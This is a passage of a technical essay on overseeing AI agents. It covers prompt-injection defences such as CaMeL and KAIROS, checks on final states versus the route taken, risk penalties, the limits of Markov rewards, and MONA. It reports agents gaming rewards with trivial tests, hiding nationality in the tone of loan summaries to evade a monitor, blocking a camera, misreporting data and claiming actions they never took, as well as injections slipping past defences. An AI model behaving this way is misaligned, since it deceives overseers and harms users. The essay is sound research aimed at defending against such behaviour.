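KAIROS's flexibility comes with a weaker guarantee. It has no access to the agent's internals, so it detects secrets by matching text at the exit, and an agent that rewords or encodes a secret can get it past the check. In a separate test, an attacker who kept rewriting the planted instructions succeeded in 8.8% of cases. Hempel and colleagues note that no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate. The argument that labels defend against splitting therefore depends on how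 labels combine, and these success rates add little support for it.

People can approve actions that the labels forbid, and the form of the approval affects how often the agent has to ask. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an e-mail that lists ten jobs. The agent has to ask ten times if a person approves each action, but only once if the person declares the e-mail trustworthy. An agent that could choose between these forms of approval needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. But declaring the e-mail trustworthy also approves any planted eleventh job that the person overlooked.

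### Labels lost between agents

Labels work only if they stay attached to the data when it passes between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. A coordinating agent obtained a list of job applicants from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The first two agents correctly treated an instruction planted in the database as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

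The repair splits each message between agents into instructions and labelled data, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the repair. The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, since attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model.

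The loss in completed tasks is shrinking as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL for each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

*CaMeLoT* adds rules about history to CaMeL, whose own policies check one tool call at a time. CaMeL writes its program in advance, so a checker can examine every path through it before anything runs. The checker can verify requirements that a stopping monitor can't enforce, such as that the agent will resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. It assumes a loop might end after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

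### Comparing a database before and after

Developers also use state checks to grade agents after a test, which lets an agent take any route to the right result. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark of simulated everyday apps, checks the apps' final databases for both required and unexpected changes. τ-bench (2024) simulates customer service and compares the final database with the one that a correct series of actions would produce. It also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as the amount of a refund.

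Later benchmarks differ in how they treat extra changes. Let R be the set of required changes and D the set of differences between the first and last states. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), the agent succeeds if D includes everything in R, even if D also includes other changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) fails the agent for any insertion, deletion or edit that the task didn't call for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* is stricter still because it checks each change as the agent makes it. The table applies these three tests to an agent whose task is to delete record 17.

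| What the agent does | Required changes present | No other differences at the end | No unauthorised change at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes 17 | pass | pass | pass |
| Deletes 17 and 18 | pass | fail | fail |
| Deletes 17 and 18, then restores 18 | pass | pass | fail |
| Shows a stranger all the records, then deletes 17 | pass | pass | pass |

The last row passes every test because reading and disclosing records doesn't change them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares final databases in 507 business cases. This comparison reveals duplicates and changes to unrelated records, but the paper uses separate checks for requirements that can't be verified from a database.

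An agent can also reach the right state by the wrong procedure, for example by skipping a required check that the customer would have passed anyway. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) introduced the term "corrupt success" for this. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), that paper found such violations in 27% to 78% of the successes that *τ-bench* reported. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. These counts include both serious and trivial lapses, so they show how often a check of the final state misses violations but don't measure the resulting harm.

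Developers can enable a state check to detect some of these violations by storing more data. If the database records each customer's confirmation and when it arrived, a refund without an earlier confirmation becomes a forbidden state.

### What the overseer has to see and specify

A state check is only as reliable as the overseer's view of the state, and an agent's own report is a poor substitute for that view. When *STAGE-Claw* (2026) graded agents on written descriptions of their changes instead of the changes themselves, it overestimated how well they had done.

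The best place for a monitor depends on what the overseer needs to know. A monitor placed where the agent calls its tools can identify a call as a bank transfer and tell which part of it names the recipient, but it misses anything the agent does through a script. A monitor at the edge of the virtual machine detects every file change and request, but has to infer what they mean. Neither can track what happens to data after someone outside receives it.

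Someone also has to specify which states are bad. Benchmark developers write down the correct result for each task, but outside a benchmark nobody knows it in advance. When its policy can't settle a case, KAIROS passes the case to a language model, which compares it with the user's request. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded were against tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the model treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

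General prohibitions avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on the task. The rule that 950 records must remain applies to every job the agent might do, but it would let the agent delete the records of a company's 50 largest customers. To prevent that, the overseer would have to decide beforehand which records matter most.

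## Harms that lie in the route

A check on the final state accepts every route to an acceptable state. Suppose a shop's agent cancels an order and gives the customer store credit. The agent may have lied that cash refunds were impossible, or read the customer's private messages to find the order number. It may have cancelled the order without asking, or used a command that had a 1% chance of cancelling every open order in the shop. In each case, the order database ends up the same as if the agent had acted properly.

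The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument about property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that whether a distribution is just depends on how the owners got their property, for example by purchase or theft, so a list of who owns what isn't enough to judge it.

### Putting the history into the state

One reply is that the order database describes the state poorly. A full enough description would include the lie, the privacy breach, the missing consent and the risk, so the routes would end in different states. This is formally correct, because adding memory of the history to the state turns any rule about history into a rule about state. But it loses much of the appeal of path independence.

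If the state includes a complete list of steps, only one route leads to each state, so even the squared penalty on each deletion counts as path-independent, though it still gives the agent an incentive to split its actions.

Including lies and privacy breaches in the state also requires the overseer to monitor the agent's steps. It has to keep the agent's messages and compare them with the facts to detect lies, and log what the agent read to detect privacy breaches. A check on the database alone avoids this monitoring, because the overseer can count the remaining records once at the end, regardless of who deleted the others or how.

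A compromise is to add only a few facts about the route, such as the number of customers the agent has misled. A lie misleads the same customer whether the agent tells it in one message or spreads it over three, so this count is split-invariant, even though the database alone doesn't determine it. A signal can therefore depend on the route without rewarding splitting, as long as the overseer counts harms instead of steps.

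Risks that don't materialise are harder to include, because even a complete log of events contains no damage. A penalty on outcomes discourages risk on average. If a command has a 1% chance of deleting 1,000 records and the penalty is 1 per deleted record, the agent's average penalty is 10 each time it runs the command. But if the chance is one in a million, the accident will probably never happen in 10,000 training runs. An overseer who judges a single run without an accident also sees nothing wrong.

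The overseer can instead estimate the probability p of a disaster at each step and charge for it immediately. Capping p at 1% per step would let the agent take a hundred 1% risks, which together have a 63% chance of causing the disaster if they are independent. Charging p itself slightly overcharges for several risks, since two 50% risks add up to 100% but have a combined probability of 75%. A charge of −ln(1 − p) is exact. It is 0.69 for each 50% risk and 1.39 for a single 75% risk, the same as for the two 50% risks together. The charge is only as accurate as the estimate of p, which the overseer can't check against a single outcome.

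### When repair should cancel a charge

An agent that deletes 100 customer records and then restores them leaves the database as it was, but those customers can't log in until the records are back. If the overseer penalizes the agent only for records missing at the end, the agent can lock customers out temporarily without penalty. If the overseer penalizes every deletion and never reduces the penalty when records are restored, an agent that deletes records by mistake has no reason to restore them.

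The overseer can penalize lasting loss and time without service separately. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each record still missing after 24 hours, plus 0.05 per record for each hour it is missing. The table shows the penalties for deleting 100 records at the start of the day.

| What the agent does next | Charge for lasting loss | Charge for lost service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores them after 1 hour | 0 | 5 | 5 |
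| Restores them after 10 hours | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Never restores them | 100 | 120 | 220 |

The agent now has a reason to repair the damage quickly, but it can't undo the penalty for the hours already passed. Splitting the deletion into ten simultaneous calls doesn't change the penalty, because the overseer measures elapsed time rather than the number of steps.

Repair should therefore cancel the charge for a lasting condition if it ends that condition for the people affected, but not a charge for harm that has already happened. Restoring a booking doesn't help a customer who missed a flight because the booking had disappeared, and deleting a leaked file doesn't help if a stranger has read it. The charge for risk should also remain, because the backup might have failed.

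Acting without consent needs similar treatment. If a customer approves a purchase afterwards, the overseer can drop the penalty for an unwanted purchase but should keep the one for not asking first. If later approval cancelled both, an agent that expected approval 95% of the time would have little reason to ask, and the other 5% of customers would lose the chance to refuse. Refunding a penalty also shouldn't reward the agent for undoing the task itself, as happened with offsetting.

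### Tasks that no reward on the current step can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, whether a designer specifies the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories.

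Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action exactly once. Suppose an agent handles two copies of a file in turn. It can keep or delete each one, and exactly one copy should survive. The state shows only which copy the agent is handling, not what it did with the other.

Let the rewards be a for keeping the first copy, b for deleting it, c for keeping the second and d for deleting it. With discount factor γ, the four possible runs have these returns:

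| First copy | Second copy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | delete | a + γd | yes |
| delete | keep | b + γc | yes |
| keep | keep | a + γc | no |
| delete | delete | b + γd | no |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable returns. If both acceptable runs had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable returns would have a higher sum. So no choice of rewards or discount factor can rank both acceptable runs above both unacceptable ones.

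Adding one bit to the state to record what the agent did with the first copy solves the problem, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 when the second choice differs from the first, and 0 otherwise. Recording how many copies are left also works, and turns the task into a rule about the final state. The theorem therefore applies to a fixed description of the state, and doesn't show that rewards can never express such tasks.

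In another of their examples, the route itself matters. An agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it is, but the state contains only its position. The designer can fix this by adding the direction of the last move to the state and penalising any change of direction.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For a known environment, their algorithm finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. If a designer doesn't know which of several environments the agent will face, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, even if each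 has a suitable one.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a later result that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same step before two possible futures only multiplies the difference in their value by γ. An overseer who values confessions violates this axiom unless the state records lies, because a confession is valuable only after a lie.

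In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), a server earns a reward for serving food only if they have washed their hands and haven't dirtied them since. One extra bit of memory is enough to track this condition. A *reward machine* formalises this use of memory by attaching a finite set of memory states to the reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that such a machine can't keep an unlimited count, for example of visits to a state. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes a version that can.

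Some tasks require more than a record of the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also studies *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is always being able to return to the starting state. To reward this, the designer needs to know what is possible from each state, just as penalising an unrealised risk requires an estimate of what might have happened.

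### Approving each step in advance

The designs so far are meant to make the verdict depend less on individual steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It addresses the *multi-step reward hack*, an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The overseer may not recognise such a strategy even after seeing all the steps.

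Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these strategies because each step gets credit for the rewards that come after it. An early step can therefore earn credit by making a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses each action a in state s to maximise only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. The forecast must not use the action's actual consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses a step. It does still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step.

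The MONA paper compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower training reward but did better on the hidden tests.

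In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

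The ordinary model scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

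In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still signalled nationality through tone. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is better evidence that the later reward encouraged the hidden signal than that the monitor's penalty did.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. With a neural network policy, ordinary training led to this behaviour in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

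MONA loses this protection if approval depends on real outcomes. In a further loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on how well a separate, frozen model did when it used the summary to make the decision. The summariser learned to use tone to influence the frozen model, and nationality affected decisions again.

### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. If the overseer's forecasts match the value of the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy, and if they match the value of following some expert, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

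Their experiments give little evidence of how much useful work is lost under MONA, because much of the lost reward was for cheating. In Camera Dropbox, adding noise to the forecasts made the agent fail more often. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored some of its performance, but planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick. The researchers advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025, because they expected monitoring to catch most reward hacking and thought the loss in performance unnecessary.

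Step size also matters, but here the danger is merging steps rather than splitting them. If the model wrote its tests and code in one step, the reward for that step would cover both, and the model would again be rewarded for writing trivial tests. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Even then, MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers to the tests.

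In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with one learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and to the camera trick, and approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this result doesn't establish that learned approval is safe.

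A narrower approach removes credit for one means of reaching a goal. In an example from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), a person is standing on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the path. The narrower approach calculates the agent's reward as if the person's position had not changed, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer path. If the person moves away for some other reason, the agent can still take the short path. The designer has to identify in advance what the agent must not use as a means, but the agent can otherwise plan ahead freely.

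### What outcome and process supervision each miss

Outcome supervision scores only the result, while process supervision scores the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable when a trustworthy program can check the answer. But outcome rewards don't penalize misconduct that doesn't change the result.

*Beyond Task Completion* measured this on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. It disqualified any success in which the agent broke a policy, misstated a policy, misreported data, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or ignored the customer's wishes or questions. The table shows the effect on success rates for three models, all older than the current flagships.

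| Model | Shop, result only | Shop, with conduct | Airline, result only | Airline, with conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In the shop tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi on results alone but below it when conduct also counted. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy forbade, Kimi's was misstating the policy, and Mistral's was misreporting data such as flight details and refund amounts. A language model found these violations, and the researchers confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline cases by hand.

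Some broken rules harm no one. A common violation in *Willful Disobedience* was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 128 of 140 runs. The instructions forbade this, but it is much less serious than telling a customer the wrong refund amount. An overseer that penalises both equally will spend much of its effort on formatting.

Process supervision has the opposite gap, because an agent can fail without taking any step that looks wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained judges only on whether their final verdict about a solution was right, then tested whether they could find the first mistake. On agent tasks, accuracy rose by 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points for two reasoning models, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper attributes this to failures such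 as missing actions and insufficient evidence, which often don't correspond to any one faulty step. For example, a customer-service agent might check an order but never issue the refund.

Combining the two kinds of supervision helps, but how they are combined matters. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) concludes from its tests that credit for steps should depend on whether the task finally succeeds, because otherwise an agent can collect step rewards without finishing. *Agentic In-Context Learning* shows that if two actions have the same total step reward but only one leads to the best outcome, the agent has no reason to prefer that one.

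The loan experiment shows that scoring the steps doesn't by itself remove the incentive to use them for something the overseer can't detect. The ordinary model was penalized at the step level and rewarded for the final decision. It avoided the penalty and earned the reward by writing summaries that looked neutral but carried a hidden signal. MONA removed the incentive to do this by not rewarding the summary for the decision that followed.

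### When the route should count

An overseer can decide whether a signal should depend on the route by comparing two routes to the same recorded state and asking whether anyone affected could fairly complain about only one of them. A customer could fairly complain about a lie, a day without service or a risk they hadn't accepted, even if the database is now correct. Deleting a file in ten calls instead of one gives nobody a fair complaint unless the extra calls slow a service down.

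The route should also count when the overseer can't reliably judge the result. A program can check whether a list is in order, so the agent's method of sorting it may not matter. Checking whether a loan decision was fair is much harder, so the overseer may learn more from how the agent reached the decision than from the decision itself.

When the route an agent takes matters as well as the outcome, the overseer should measure the harm or risk itself, such as the number of people misled, the hours of lost service or the probability of a disaster. An agent that spreads one lie over ten messages then receives the same penalty as one that tells it in a single message.
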